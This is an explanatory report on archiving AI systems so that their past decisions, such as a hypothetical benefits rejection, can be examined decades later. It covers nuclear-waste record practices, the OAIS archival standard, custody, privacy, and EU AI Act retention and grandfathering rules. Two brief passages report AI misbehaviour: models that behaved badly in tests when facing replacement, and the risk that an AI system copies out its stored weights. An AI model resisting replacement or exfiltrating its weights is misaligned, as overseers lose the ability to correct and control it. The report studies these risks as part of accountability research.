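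The best example comes from Japan, where some coastal villages have stones warning of tsunamis. A tsunami destroyed the village of Aneyoshi in 1896, and the survivors rebuilt it in the same place. After another tsunami struck in 1933, the villagers moved uphill and put up a stone inscribed with a warning not to build below it. Accounts of the village credit the stone with saving it in 1960 and 2011. Elsewhere, many people ignored similar stones or did not know about them. The NEA found that stones worked where schools taught about them and communities held commemorations. That conclusion draws partly on media reports, and nobody can separate the effect of the stones from that of the lessons.

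The French nuclear waste agency supported the development of a sapphire disc that might preserve records for up to a million years. It then had to ask which languages and pictures to put on the disc, and how later people would interpret them.

Some mechanisms are also easy to test. The US Office of Legacy Management, which has looked after former nuclear weapons sites since 2003, can check whether land use controls still work by submitting a fake application for a permit to drill a water well. An authority that uses AI could similarly check whether its staff can explain an old decision by sending them a request from an invented claimant.

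### The set of essential records

The NEA also developed two new instruments, because a repository project can generate tens of thousands of documents and a later reader may be unable to find the important ones. The first, the set of essential records, is a small selection of original documents for specialists and decision makers. The NEA sets out how a programme should compile it:

1. The agency building the repository writes rules for selecting records, together with regulators, archivists and other interested people.
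2. It starts selecting as soon as it has chosen a site, while the people who wrote the documents are still available.
3. It considers what later readers might want to do. The NEA suggests three possibilities: carrying out their own safety assessment, tracing why earlier people made their decisions, and retrieving material from the repository.
4. It reviews the set regularly while the repository operates, and people add some records from the monitoring that follows closure.
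5. It makes at least two copies and gives one to the national archives, which look after it in the longer term.

Choosing original documents matters for accountability because later readers can check the agency's safety argument instead of relying on its account. But the agency still leads the selection of the evidence others will use to judge it. The NEA recognised that selection could introduce bias, and recommended that outsiders such as engineers, teachers and local representatives review and test the results. That would help, though outsiders can't easily notice that a document is missing if they have never heard of it.

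The method is still at an early stage. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), owned by Sweden's nuclear power companies, tried it in autumn 2022 on the geological model for its planned spent fuel repository. SKB's *Preservation of information* reports that the method worked at an overview level but needed more detail and adaptation for different subjects. In autumn 2025 SKB began applying it to a separate repository for short-lived waste. *The medium and the message* explains that an NEA expert group has also been working on which records such a set should contain.

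### The key information file

The second instrument, the key information file, is a single document of about 40 pages for people with no specialist knowledge. It describes where the repository is, what it contains, how it works and why it exists, with a short history of the decisions behind it. It also gives the location of the set of essential records, which refers back to the file. The NEA wants countries to use a standard format and distribute the file widely.

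The agency responsible for the repository would probably prepare the file, but the NEA recommends writing it with local people, teachers and communication specialists. Copies would go to town halls, schools, libraries and websites. Later generations would revise the wording, correct the content and move it to new media. Several versions may circulate at once, so readers would need to know which is the latest.

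An official summary can also flatter the officials who commissioned it. The NEA gives the example of a file that describes the choice of site as democratic while local history records a dispute, and suggests that the contradiction might prompt people to look up the older records. This is another reason for separate institutions to preserve different accounts, even if the accounts sometimes conflict.

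### Sweden's file

Sweden has published such a file for its spent fuel repository at Forsmark. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and SKB announced in January 2025 that it had broken ground, according to Radwaste Solutions' *Document to preserve Swedish repository information across generations* (2025). SKB expects to seal the repository towards the end of the century. It commissioned the file from Thomas Keating and Anna Storm of Linköping University, who spent three years collecting opinions from experts and the public, old and young.

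Before they finished, the researchers wrote in The Conversation that they planned to publish the file in 2024, keep copies at the entrance to the repository and at the National Archives in Stockholm, translate it into several languages, and have someone update it every ten years. They also reported that, in organisations they had worked with, a single person's retirement had more than once in recent years halted a whole programme for communicating the memory of nuclear waste, or even led to the loss of its knowledge. They did not name the programmes, so it is hard to say how common this is, but it fits the NEA's finding that staff changes cause loss of knowledge.

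The file, published in 2025, is a 42-page booklet containing a summary, critical information and instructions for the future, at first only in English (Linköping University, 2025). It has professional illustrations and a coded message on the cover, which the researchers hope will make people curious enough to share it. Later readers are asked to update the text, move it to new media if necessary, and keep the subject alive through school lessons and stories. As of March 2025, the plan was still to deposit the booklet in the National Archives and to place a version printed on ceramic tablets in an old salt mine in Austria, as part of a private archive called Memory of Mankind.

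But nobody had agreed to do the updates. SKB was willing to contribute in some form but said it had no formal responsibility for them. Keating thought one reason was that SKB is not meant to exist after it completes the repository. In March 2025 it was not clear who would be responsible for the first revision, which is due in about 2035, when many of the people who worked on the original will probably still be alive.

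The NEA's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (November 2025) comes from an expert group that is looking for new ways to keep people aware of repositories.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison with AI is weakest on safety. Engineers design a repository to contain its waste without anyone looking after it. In all 12 countries whose rules the NEA compared, the safety analysis must show that it will do so even if people lose every record and forget the site, so preserved knowledge is an additional protection. The benefits system has no such fallback, because it will go on recommending rejections if everyone who understands it leaves. Although Finland can reasonably plan for people to forget Onkalo, no authority should plan to forget an AI system that is still running. An authority can, however, switch off an AI system that nobody understands any more, which is impossible with plutonium.

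The benefits system would also change more than a repository does. A repository's contents are fixed once it closes, so an agency can eventually finish most of the record. At 13 months per model, the benefits system would go through about nine models between ten-year updates. The authority would need to revise its summary at each major change and keep every dated edition, because someone asking about 2029 needs the 2029 version.

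A repository also has neighbours with a lasting reason to care about it. Benefit claimants live all over the country and mostly don't know one another, so a disability organisation might be the nearest substitute for a host community. Digital records are much easier to copy than a repository's physical samples or markers, so storing them in several places costs little. But hundreds of authorities may use the same model with different settings and rules, and a preserved copy would not show how any one of them used it.

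Knowledge about AI systems is probably harder to preserve than knowledge about nuclear waste because of who owns it. Sweden's nuclear power companies have a legal duty to manage their waste and pay for it, yet they made no firm arrangement for updating a 42-page booklet. A software supplier with no similar duty has even less reason to prepare for readers in 2048, and may regard its records as trade secrets. The NEA found that the risk of loss is especially high when a project ends and its responsibilities pass to another body.

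Most of the NEA's findings about how knowledge is lost also apply to AI systems, because they concern budgets, staff and badly labelled data more than radiation. The two new instruments would also work fairly well for AI. A set of essential records for the benefits system would let a later auditor repeat the original tests for bias, trace who approved the system and why, and reopen old claims. A short public file would list each model's dates, what the system did and who holds the logs. In 2048, the woman could learn from that file alone that software had screened her claim in 2029, and where to send her request.

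There is less evidence that these remedies work than that knowledge was lost. The set of essential records and the key information file are too new for anyone to have relied on them a generation later. The NEA accepts that nobody can show today that information will last a thousand years, and would judge success by whether each generation takes over the responsibility and passes it on.

Some American members of the initiative also questioned spending money now to prevent costs that may never arise. That objection is stronger for waste that might affect someone in ten thousand years than for the benefits system, whose claimants are already alive and may need the records within twenty years.

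## Archiving an AI system so that it can be examined later

The NEA's set of essential records consists of documents, which a later specialist can read. An archive for an AI system also has to hold software, because specialists can answer some questions about the system only by running it.

### What an examiner would need

Suppose a court in 2048 appoints an engineer to examine the woman's rejection. The engineer would want eight things, which three organisations held between them in 2029.

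| Item | What it would show about the 2029 rejection | Who held it in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model responds to her claim, and to the same claim with one detail changed | AI developer |
| Code | How the system found her documents, sent them to the model and turned the answer into a recommendation | Company that built the system |
| Running environment (hardware, operating system, software libraries, settings) | Whether a rerun is likely to behave like the original | Developer and company |
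| Instructions given to the model | What the company told the model to look for and when to suspect fraud | Company |
| Description of the training data | Whether the model learned from material that could explain a bias | Developer |
| Test results | Which errors people already knew about | All three |
| Change history | Which version of everything else was in use that day | All three |
| Reasons for approval | Who accepted the error rate, and on what evidence | Authority |

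The engineer would also need the log of the woman's own claim and the documents she sent. In *Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget*, the blogger metaarchivist recommends keeping a similar set of records for machine-learning systems, including the architecture, the plan for how the weights combine in a calculation. The weights are a very long list of numbers, and an engineer without the architecture would not know how to calculate with them.

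With all of this, the engineer could test whether the woman's nationality affected the model's recommendation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the engineer might submit the 2029 claim 100 times, change only her nationality, and submit it another 100 times. If the model recommended rejection 90 times in the first set and 40 times in the second, the court would have strong evidence that nationality mattered. Without the weights, the engineer could still compare the recommendations on thousands of logged claims. That might reveal a disadvantage for one group, but it would be harder to separate the effect of nationality from the effects of other factors that tend to accompany it.

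An authority that can keep only part of the list should probably start with the logs, the instructions and the reasons for approval. They take up little space compared with their value, and the woman could learn most of what she wants to know from them.

Even a developer that keeps its models may not keep the right version. vale.rocks' *AI Model History Is Being Lost* warns that developers change models quickly and have little inclination to keep each intermediate version. If the developer adjusted its model in March 2029 and kept only the December version, the engineer would test a slightly different model from the one that assessed the woman's claim.

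### The OAIS standard

Archivists have a standard framework for keeping digital material usable, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose members include NASA and the European Space Agency, first issued it in 2002. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also publishes it, and *Space Data System Practices* (2025) is ISO's third edition. "Open" refers to the standard's development in open forums, and an OAIS archive may restrict access to its holdings. The framework sets out an archive's responsibilities and vocabulary but leaves the choice of software and storage to the archive.

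CCSDS's *Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS)* (2020), a draft of the current edition, describes how material moves through an archive. The producer and the archive first agree what the producer will hand over, in what formats and when. The producer then sends a submission package. For the benefits system, the authority could require one at the launch in 2028 and another at every change of model. Early deposit matters because, as CCSDS points out, much of the supporting information is available only when people create the original, or is much easier to get then. The agreement should also say whether the deposit includes any web pages the documents link to.

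The archive turns the submission into an archival package, which is the version it preserves. This contains the material itself and the representation information that a reader needs to make sense of it. It also contains five kinds of description:

- Provenance, which covers where the material came from, who has held it and what they did to it
- Context, such as why somebody made it and how it relates to other material
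- Reference, meaning an identifier that distinguishes it from everything else
- Fixity, the evidence that nobody has altered it without a record
- Access rights, including the archive's own permission to copy and convert it

When somebody makes a request, the archive prepares a delivery package containing some or all of what it holds. The court's engineer might receive the weights, code and full logs, while the woman might receive her own file and an explanation in plain language.

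The contents of the archival package depend on who is expected to read it. An OAIS archive has to define these readers, its "designated community", and work out what they already know. In 2030 they might be the authority's own engineers, who know that status code 7 in the log means "refer to an investigator", but by 2048 they might be court experts who have never seen the code list or worked with a language model that old.

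The representation information therefore has to grow as the readers change. In 2030 the archive might need only the code list. By 2040 it might need to add a description of the file format and an explanation of how companies gave instructions to models. By 2048 it would also need the benefit rules that applied in 2029. Each explanation is itself a file that may need explaining, so the archive needs a network of documents that extends until readers can understand the rest from what they already know. The archive can keep just enough for its intended readers, or keep more so that less specialised people can follow too. For accountability, the larger set seems worth paying for, since a claimant's lawyer is as likely to need the file as an engineer is.

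An archive succeeds if its intended readers can understand the material without "special resources not widely available, including named individuals". This standard is close to Tallam's interpretive continuity. *Managing Research Data in Big Science* (2012) likewise says that an archive should assume that the people who produced the data have "died, retired, or forgotten their email addresses".

The 2025 edition made this easier to test by introducing preservation objectives, which should be specific, achievable and measurable. The benefits authority might set the objective that an outside auditor, using only the archive, can find the model version, instructions and documents behind any sampled decision within two working days. If the auditor has to ask a retired official for missing information, the archive has not met the objective and should add that information.

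An OAIS archive must also plan for its own closure. It has to give its successor complete packages, including details of how their parts fit together, because a successor that receives only the files may be unable to preserve them.

### Checking that nothing has changed

Archives detect damage with a checksum or cryptographic hash. A program reads the whole file and calculates a short string from it, perhaps 64 characters long. With a good hash, changing a single bit in a two-terabyte file produces a very different string. The archive can repeat the calculation every year and replace any copy whose string has changed.

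The hash has to be kept where the holder of the file cannot alter it, or a dishonest holder could change both. A hash helps when a model is secret, because the developer could publish the hash of its weights in 2029 without revealing anything useful about them. If the developer produced a file in 2048, the engineer could confirm that it was the same file.

However, a matching hash does not show that the developer used that file to process claims. InterPARES, an international research project on trustworthy electronic records, has terms for this difference. *Trusted Data Forever* (Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues, 2022) describes a trustworthy record as reliable (people can trust its content), accurate (it is unchanged) and authentic (its identity and integrity are intact). A matching hash is good evidence of accuracy. To establish that the deposited model is the one in service, the archive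 could send the same few hundred test claims to both models on the day of deposit, compare the answers and keep the results.

### Migration and emulation

Digital storage wears out and software becomes obsolete, so an archive cannot leave a package untouched for twenty years. One option is migration, which means moving the material to new storage or converting it to a new form. CCSDS distinguishes four types of migration, in increasing order of risk.

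| Type | What changes | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshment | Only the physical medium, for an identical one | Replacing a worn disk with an exact copy |
| Replication | Possibly the type of medium, but no bits of the package | Moving the weights from disk to tape |
| Repackaging | The information that holds the package together | Arranging the same files in new folders |
| Transformation | The material itself or its description | Converting the weights to a new number format |

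Lossless compression changes the file but allows the archive to recover every original bit. Rounding weights from 16 bits to 8 permanently discards information. Developers often do this to make models cheaper to run, and most answers may stay the same. But answers in borderline cases are the most likely to change, and those are also the cases that end up in court. An archive that converts the weights should keep the original file as well.

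The other option is emulation, in which new software imitates the old machine so that the old programs still run. One successful emulator can run everything written for that machine, but CCSDS considers the obstacles to emulating hardware substantial. An emulator may not reproduce the old machine's timing or its connections to other devices, and old programs may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Large language models also run on many specialised processors at once, so emulating that hardware might be extremely slow.

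A third route, possible with a language model, is for later engineers to write new software to run the old weights. The core calculation is mainly multiplication and addition, and a short document can describe the architecture clearly. CCSDS likewise advises gathering explicit descriptions of how data is organised and what it means, because working software is harder to preserve than information. The new software might not reproduce every word, because two computers can add the same numbers in a different order or round them differently, and so occasionally choose a different word. The archive should therefore keep a set of test claims with the original model's answers, and decide in advance how much difference is acceptable.

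Physicists have already faced some of these difficulties at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the ATLAS experiment uses machine learning in its analyses. In *Machine-learning preservation from ATLAS' view*, Procter (2025) discusses how hard it is to rerun such an analysis years after publication, and lists changing software dependencies and access to the right input data among the problems. A benefits authority that rents its model is in a worse position than these physicists, who control their own code and data.

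### A model that depends on other services

The benefits system searched the authority's own files for the woman's claim, but it might also have looked up a medical code in a hospital database and sent everything to the developer's servers, which added their own safety instructions and filters. Saving the web page that the caseworker saw would capture almost none of this. In *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future*, Rodriguez and Thierstein describe the same problem with the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which can store static pages but not functions that depend on a live server.

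The authority should record what each outside service returned, because emulating every service is unrealistic. The log for the woman's claim would contain the search results, the database's reply, the full text sent to the model and the model's full answer. In 2048 the engineer could run the archived model with these recorded replies in place of the services that have disappeared.

A recording of the search results works for repeating the original decision but less well for experiments. If the engineer changes the woman's nationality, the search program might have found different documents, which the recording would not contain. The authority would also have to preserve the search program and a dated copy of its index, or the engineer would have to test only how the model responds to the original documents.

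In an InterPARES study of emergency telephone calls, Frontoni and colleagues describe plans to preserve call data so that researchers could replay a past disaster. They note that the data usually lists the calls and responses but omits the weather, traffic and other events that caused people to call. They also warn that outsiders might misread the data without the tacit knowledge of the organisation that collected it. A log of benefit decisions might likewise show a sudden rise in fraud referrals in May 2029 but omit the minister's speech in April that caused it.

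### Keeping the file and keeping it running

Storing even a very large model is fairly easy. If a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and each takes two bytes, the weights take 2 terabytes. At that size, one copy of each of the benefits system's 18 models takes 36 terabytes, and three copies of each take 108. For comparison, Frontoni and colleagues reported that the US National Archives held 1,323 terabytes of electronic data.

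The logs could take more space than the models. If the documents and recorded replies for each claim took up 10 megabytes, 300,000 claims a year would produce 3 terabytes annually and 60 terabytes over twenty years, or 180 with three copies. Hundreds of authorities could also share one deposit of a model, but each would need to keep its own logs.

Keeping a model ready to run costs more than storing it on a disk, because the system has to load the weights into its processors' working memory to answer at a normal speed. If each processor had 100 gigabytes of memory, a 2-terabyte model would need at least 20 of them just to hold its weights. Somebody would also have to replace failed parts and keep the software compatible. According to Anthropic, the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models.

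An archive could store the model files and rent processors for a week each year to check that each model still answers the test claims correctly, instead of keeping every model running. Most of the cost would then be skilled labour. If nobody has started a model for ten years, its files may still be intact, but the court would have to pay someone to find out what is missing, and that person might not succeed.

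### What developers have promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. When Anthropic retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and preserve the transcripts in a report with the company's own analysis. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, and asked the company to standardise the process and give more support to users attached to particular models.

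Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping old models: some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, users valued particular models, researchers could still learn from old ones, and models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. The company described the last reason as the most speculative. It did not list accountability to people affected by a model's past decisions, although keeping old models for research would help with that.

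Anthropic's promise covers a model's weights and a report, but makes no mention of a customer's instructions, code written by other companies, or a right for a court's engineer to examine the model. The interviews are also weak evidence of what a model did in 2029, and an engineer would learn much more from logs. Anthropic itself warned that a model's answers may depend on the context and on its trust in the company.

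The company went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model and that others can apply for access through the programming interface. The company also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months, because it had asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic chose this model partly because users and researchers were fond of it, which might not be true of a model used in a benefits system, and did not commit to doing the same for others.

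OpenAI's experience also shows that whether a withdrawn model returns depends heavily on who wants it back. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in 2025, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February but make no changes to its programming interface for the time being. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* reports that business customers kept GPT-4o in some customised versions until 3 April. Subscribers can threaten to leave, but a benefit claimant can't because she is not the developer's customer, and she may not learn for twenty years that she needs the model.

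A promise that lasts as long as the company is also uncertain when an archive matters most. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors might treat the weights as an asset to sell. A buyer might honour the promise, but the authority would be unwise to rely on that.

### Who should hold the archive

The developer is the natural first custodian because it already has the weights, the people who understand them and the machines to run them. But it also has a reason to get rid of anything embarrassing, and a court would be asking it for evidence against itself.

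An escrow agent is an independent firm that holds material and releases it if an agreed event occurs. Software buyers often use one to obtain a supplier's source code after a bankruptcy. The benefits authority could have required the small company to deposit its code and instructions in 2028, to be released if the company closed. That would have solved much of the problem in 2035 at modest cost. But a large AI developer might refuse to deposit its weights for one customer. The agent is also a private firm, and someone has to keep paying it.

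National archives are more likely to last, and keeping evidence of what governments did is already part of their job. They are less well prepared to run old models. The current phase of the InterPARES project, called I Trust AI, brings together archivists and computer scientists, but it mainly studies how archives can use AI in their own work. One of its studies, for example, uses AI to find text and notaries' signs on old parchments. Such work may help archivists develop the skills they need, but it does not cover how to preserve a language model.

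*A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (Candela, Dobreva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pilot for preserving AI models along with their training data, infrastructure and software dependencies. The pilot would test a repeatable procedure on datasets from institutions such as Europeana, a European platform for digital collections, and the National Library of Scotland. The proposal leaves open whether an archive should keep the training data or only a description of it, how much to keep and where, how people should document their use of AI as models change, and what the environmental impact would be. Candela and colleagues call AI preservation a largely unaddressed area, and the pilot has not yet produced results.

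An international body would be less exposed to a change of government in one country. CERN has run an archive based on OAIS since 2025, though the platform is available only from inside the laboratory and CERN uses it for its own scientific and historical material. An equivalent for AI would need a treaty or similar agreement, and governments might refuse to deposit models they consider important to national security.

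GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, placed 21 terabytes of data on 186 reels of film in its Arctic Code Vault in Svalbard, Norway, in 2020. At the same density, our trillion-parameter model would fit on 18 reels. This is a very passive kind of custody. Film needs no electricity and cannot be hacked remotely, but it is poorly suited to records that somebody must update and check every year. Rodriguez and Thierstein also note that most popular AI models are proprietary, so no archive can store them this way without the companies' cooperation.

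For the benefits system, dividing the archive among several custodians seems better than choosing one. The national archive could hold the logs, instructions, test results and approval file, along with a public guide resembling the key information file for a nuclear repository. The developer could keep the weights, and an independent body could hold a sealed second copy. Splitting the evidence creates a new risk, because the pieces are useful together only if every custodian uses the same identifiers. The authority would have to set these identifiers in 2028.

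### Secrecy, theft, privacy and copyright

Developers spend heavily on their models and treat the weights as trade secrets. In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) accept that restricting access to outdated models is a reasonable interest, but want developers and policymakers to balance it against preserving the models and allowing research. One way to do this is a sealed deposit, in which a custodian holds the files but can open them only under agreed conditions, such as a court order or the developer's bankruptcy.

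Access can also come in stages:

1. Anyone can see that the deposit exists, its date, its hash and a short description of the system.
2. A claimant can see the log and documents for her own claim.
3. An approved auditor can send test claims to the archived model on the custodian's machines and take away only the answers.
4. A court can order direct examination of the weights if the answers do not settle the matter.

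The third stage would probably be enough for the woman's case, because the engineer can find out how the model treats her claim without a copy of the weights. A sealed deposit might turn out to be incomplete when it is opened, so the custodian should run the test claims before accepting it.

The risk of theft is a more serious objection. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom asks what Anthropic should do if it discovers, after release, that a model can help people build biological weapons. Someone might steal the stored weights, or an AI system might copy them out. Haggstrom thinks keeping them could then be unacceptably reckless. Because such a case is plausible, he thinks Anthropic should not have committed to preserving model weights. One of his readers suggested, as a compromise, an offline vault where researchers could study the model until a fixed deletion date.

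Haggstrom's argument is strong for a model with dangerous abilities, and an absolute promise to preserve every model looks unwise. The argument is weaker for the far larger number of systems whose models could do little harm if stolen. A deletion date may also pass before people discover the damage. If the developer had deleted the benefits model after ten years, the woman would have been nine years too late. When a model is too dangerous to keep, the authority should at least run a wide range of test claims before it is deleted and preserve the results as evidence.

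Encryption can protect the files that remain, but it introduces another way to lose them. If only one person holds the key and loses it, the archive has in effect lost the model. Secret sharing divides the key among several holders so that some minimum number of them can rebuild it. Suppose five institutions each hold a share, with the same 1% yearly risk of loss as in the earlier calculation. Each then has a 74% chance of keeping its share for thirty years. If any three shares can rebuild the key, the chance that enough survive is about 89%, compared with 22% if all five are required. A thief would still have to compromise three institutions. The holders could raise the 89% figure by checking their shares regularly and issuing new ones when any went missing.

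Privacy can conflict with accountability even if nobody steals the logs. They contain medical details about hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom would never agree to have those details kept for decades. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, with exceptions that include legal claims and archiving in the public interest. Those exceptions do not allow an authority to keep everything for any purpose. The authority could replace names with codes, store the list matching codes to names separately, and let auditors look for patterns without seeing who anyone is.

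Erasure requests will still pose difficult choices. A man who resents a false suspicion of fraud may want it removed, although his record is part of the evidence that the system suspected people like him too often. The authority could remove his details and keep a note of when it did so and under what rule. An OAIS archive may already delete material only under an approved strategy. The weights are harder to correct, because a model may have memorised personal details from its training data and developers have no simple way to remove one person's details. Restricting access to the model reduces the exposure but does not erase the data.

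The training data raises the most copyright problems. An archive that copied all of it might need permission from a huge number of authors and publishers. Keeping a list of sources with dates and hashes would avoid most of the copying, but the engineer could then check only material that still exists somewhere. If many of the sources were web pages, much of that material would probably be gone by 2048. A national archive or library with a legal right to collect published material could hold some of the originals under restricted access.

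An authority can avoid part of this trouble by buying a system built on a model with published weights. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone with a suitable licence can keep a copy. If such a model is good enough to assess disability claims, the authority could store the exact version it uses, run its own tests and share the file with its auditors. The woman's chance of an answer in 2048 would then no longer depend on the developer keeping a copy. The authority would still have to protect the claimants' records, and a published model might come with little information about its training data.

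## Legal duties to keep records and to bring old systems under new rules

An archive can hold only material that someone has kept. The benefits authority could secure most of the material by contract in 2028, but a supplier that refuses the authority's terms will keep only what the law requires. In the European Union (EU), those requirements come mainly from the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

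The Act's strictest record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If the authority is in an EU country, its system almost certainly qualifies as high-risk. A company can argue that its system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk, but it must document that judgement and register the system. That argument would be hard to make for software that recommends rejecting disability claims. Under the Act, the small company that built the system is the provider and the authority is the deployer.

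### What the AI Act requires people to keep

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, a provider must keep five kinds of document for ten years after it puts a high-risk system on the market or into service:

- The technical documentation, which has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements
- The documentation of its quality management, such as its procedures for testing and for handling changes
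- Any changes approved by a notified body, an outside organisation that assesses products
- Any decisions and other documents that a notified body issued
- The EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally states that the system complies

Each country must also decide how the documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or stops trading within the ten years. Article 18 doesn't specify a method, so one country might require providers to deposit them with a regulator, while another relies on whoever winds up the company to keep them.

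The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep the technical documentation for the same ten years. This is a partial safeguard: a second party holds the documents, but the small company would not need a representative if it were based in the EU.

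Providers keep these documents for the national authorities that supervise AI, and Article 18 gives claimants no right to see them. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the supervising authority when they need them for their work. The woman might therefore have to persuade an equality body to look into her case.

The period for logs is much shorter. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change that period. If the authority rejected the woman's claim in March 2029 and treated the minimum as enough, it could delete the log in September. She would seem to have a good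 argument that six months is not appropriate for a decision that affects a pension nineteen years later, but the log would have been deleted long before she made it.

The logs might also lack what she needs. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. For all other systems it covers, the log must record events relevant to spotting risks, detecting major changes and monitoring the system. A log could plausibly meet that standard without containing the documents the model processed. The large AI developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the benefits system, so Articles 19 and 26 do not cover the logs on its own servers. The company and the developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply, and the authority would have to make sure the agreement mentions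 logs.

The public body's reasons for using the system should appear in the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires it to complete before first use. The assessment covers how the public body will use the system and for how long, who it could harm, how staff will supervise it and how people can complain. The public body sends the results to the supervising authority and updates the assessment when something changes. Article 27 doesn't say how long old versions must be kept.

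The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also order the companies it supervises to keep any data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. But it mainly supervises systems built by the company that developed the underlying model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The benefits system combines one company's software with another company's model, so national authorities supervise it instead.

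### How older systems come under the Act

Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to Cooley, a law firm, it entered into force on 27 July. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products have until 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They also softened the duty to make staff competent in AI.

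The delay also exempts more systems, because Article 111 uses the same dates to decide which systems count as old. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the wording before and after the amendment. Originally, a high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2026 came under the Act only if its design later changed significantly. The cut-off now follows the new start dates. An employer's recruitment system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old wording, but is now exempt unless its design changes significantly. For AI in regulated products, the cut-off is now two years later.

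Exempting existing systems from new rules is called grandfathering, and here the exemption has no end date for private operators. According to the Parliament and the Council, a provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model under the exemption, as long as the design stays the same. A company could sell one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 and another 500 in the 2030s, and all of them would be exempt.

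The Act's exemption for old systems gives private operators a reason to leave them unchanged, even when they know the designs are flawed. Suppose a private lender uses an exempt system to assess loans. A fairer and more accurate model would cost €200,000 and save €300,000 in bad loans, but the change would also bring the system under the Act, adding €250,000 for documentation, testing and supervision. The lender would lose €150,000 by making the improvement. If it had to comply with the Act anyway, it would gain €100,000.

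Nobody can measure how strong this incentive is until the rules apply. It will probably be weakest for systems built on rented models, because the developer will eventually withdraw the model and force a change. A lender that owns its model can leave it unchanged for decades. The Act's bans still apply to grandfathered systems, as do data protection and discrimination law.

Still, there are reasonable arguments for grandfathering. A provider may be unable to reconstruct how its staff chose training data ten years earlier, and some owners would switch off a useful system rather than try. A five- or ten-year exemption would address much of this concern without rewarding owners who never change their systems.

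Public authorities already have a deadline of this sort. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The original Act set that date, and the Omnibus did not change it. If the authority had launched its system in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the system would have counted as old and the woman would have had much less protection. The authority would have had no duty under the AI Act to keep a log of her rejection in 2029, unless it had significantly changed the design by then.

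The 2030 deadline also comes too late for the ten-year retention period in Article 18 to cover some older systems. If an authority put a system into service in 2015, that period ended in 2025, five years before the duty to comply begins. Read literally, Article 18 would never require the provider to keep anything about that system. A court might well reject this odd result, since the Act separately requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date, but a legislator could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

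### Ten years for a system that lasts twenty

The benefits system started in January 2028, after the cut-off, so the Act applies to it from its first day. The company must keep the original documentation until January 2038, ten years before the example ends. The company closes in 2035, but national bankruptcy rules should keep the documents available until then. After January 2038, nobody has a duty under Article 18 to keep them, even though the system is still running.

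The drafters could have tied the documentation period to how long a system is expected to last or be used. Article 13 requires the provider to state the system's expected lifetime in its instructions, and Article 27 requires the authority to describe how long it intends to use the system. Even if both wrote "20 years" in 2028, the documentation period would still be ten years.

A later change may start a new retention period, depending partly on who makes it and how large it is. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 25, anyone other than the provider who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including keeping documentation. If the authority itself replaced the model in June 2029 and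 this counted as a substantial modification, the natural reading is that it would have to keep documentation of the modified system until June 2039.

Article 18 does not settle whether a new retention period begins when the original provider modifies its own system. It seems more sensible to assume that one does, since the modified system needs fresh documentation. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) reports in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the AI Office is writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. These guidelines may clarify the point.

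Even a new period starting in 2038 would not help the woman much, because it would protect documentation of the 2038 version and she needs documentation of the 2029 version. The provider could also plan its model changes in advance. If the original assessment in 2028 covered routine replacement of the model, subject to set tests, the later replacements might not count as substantial. All the documentation might then fall under the single period that ends in January 2038.

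Under Article 25, once somebody else substantially modifies a system, the original company is no longer considered the provider of "that specific AI system". It must cooperate with the new provider and supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, but it might argue that its own ten-year duty has ended. The authority should therefore obtain a complete copy of the documents before it changes the system.

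### Claims that can outlive the evidence

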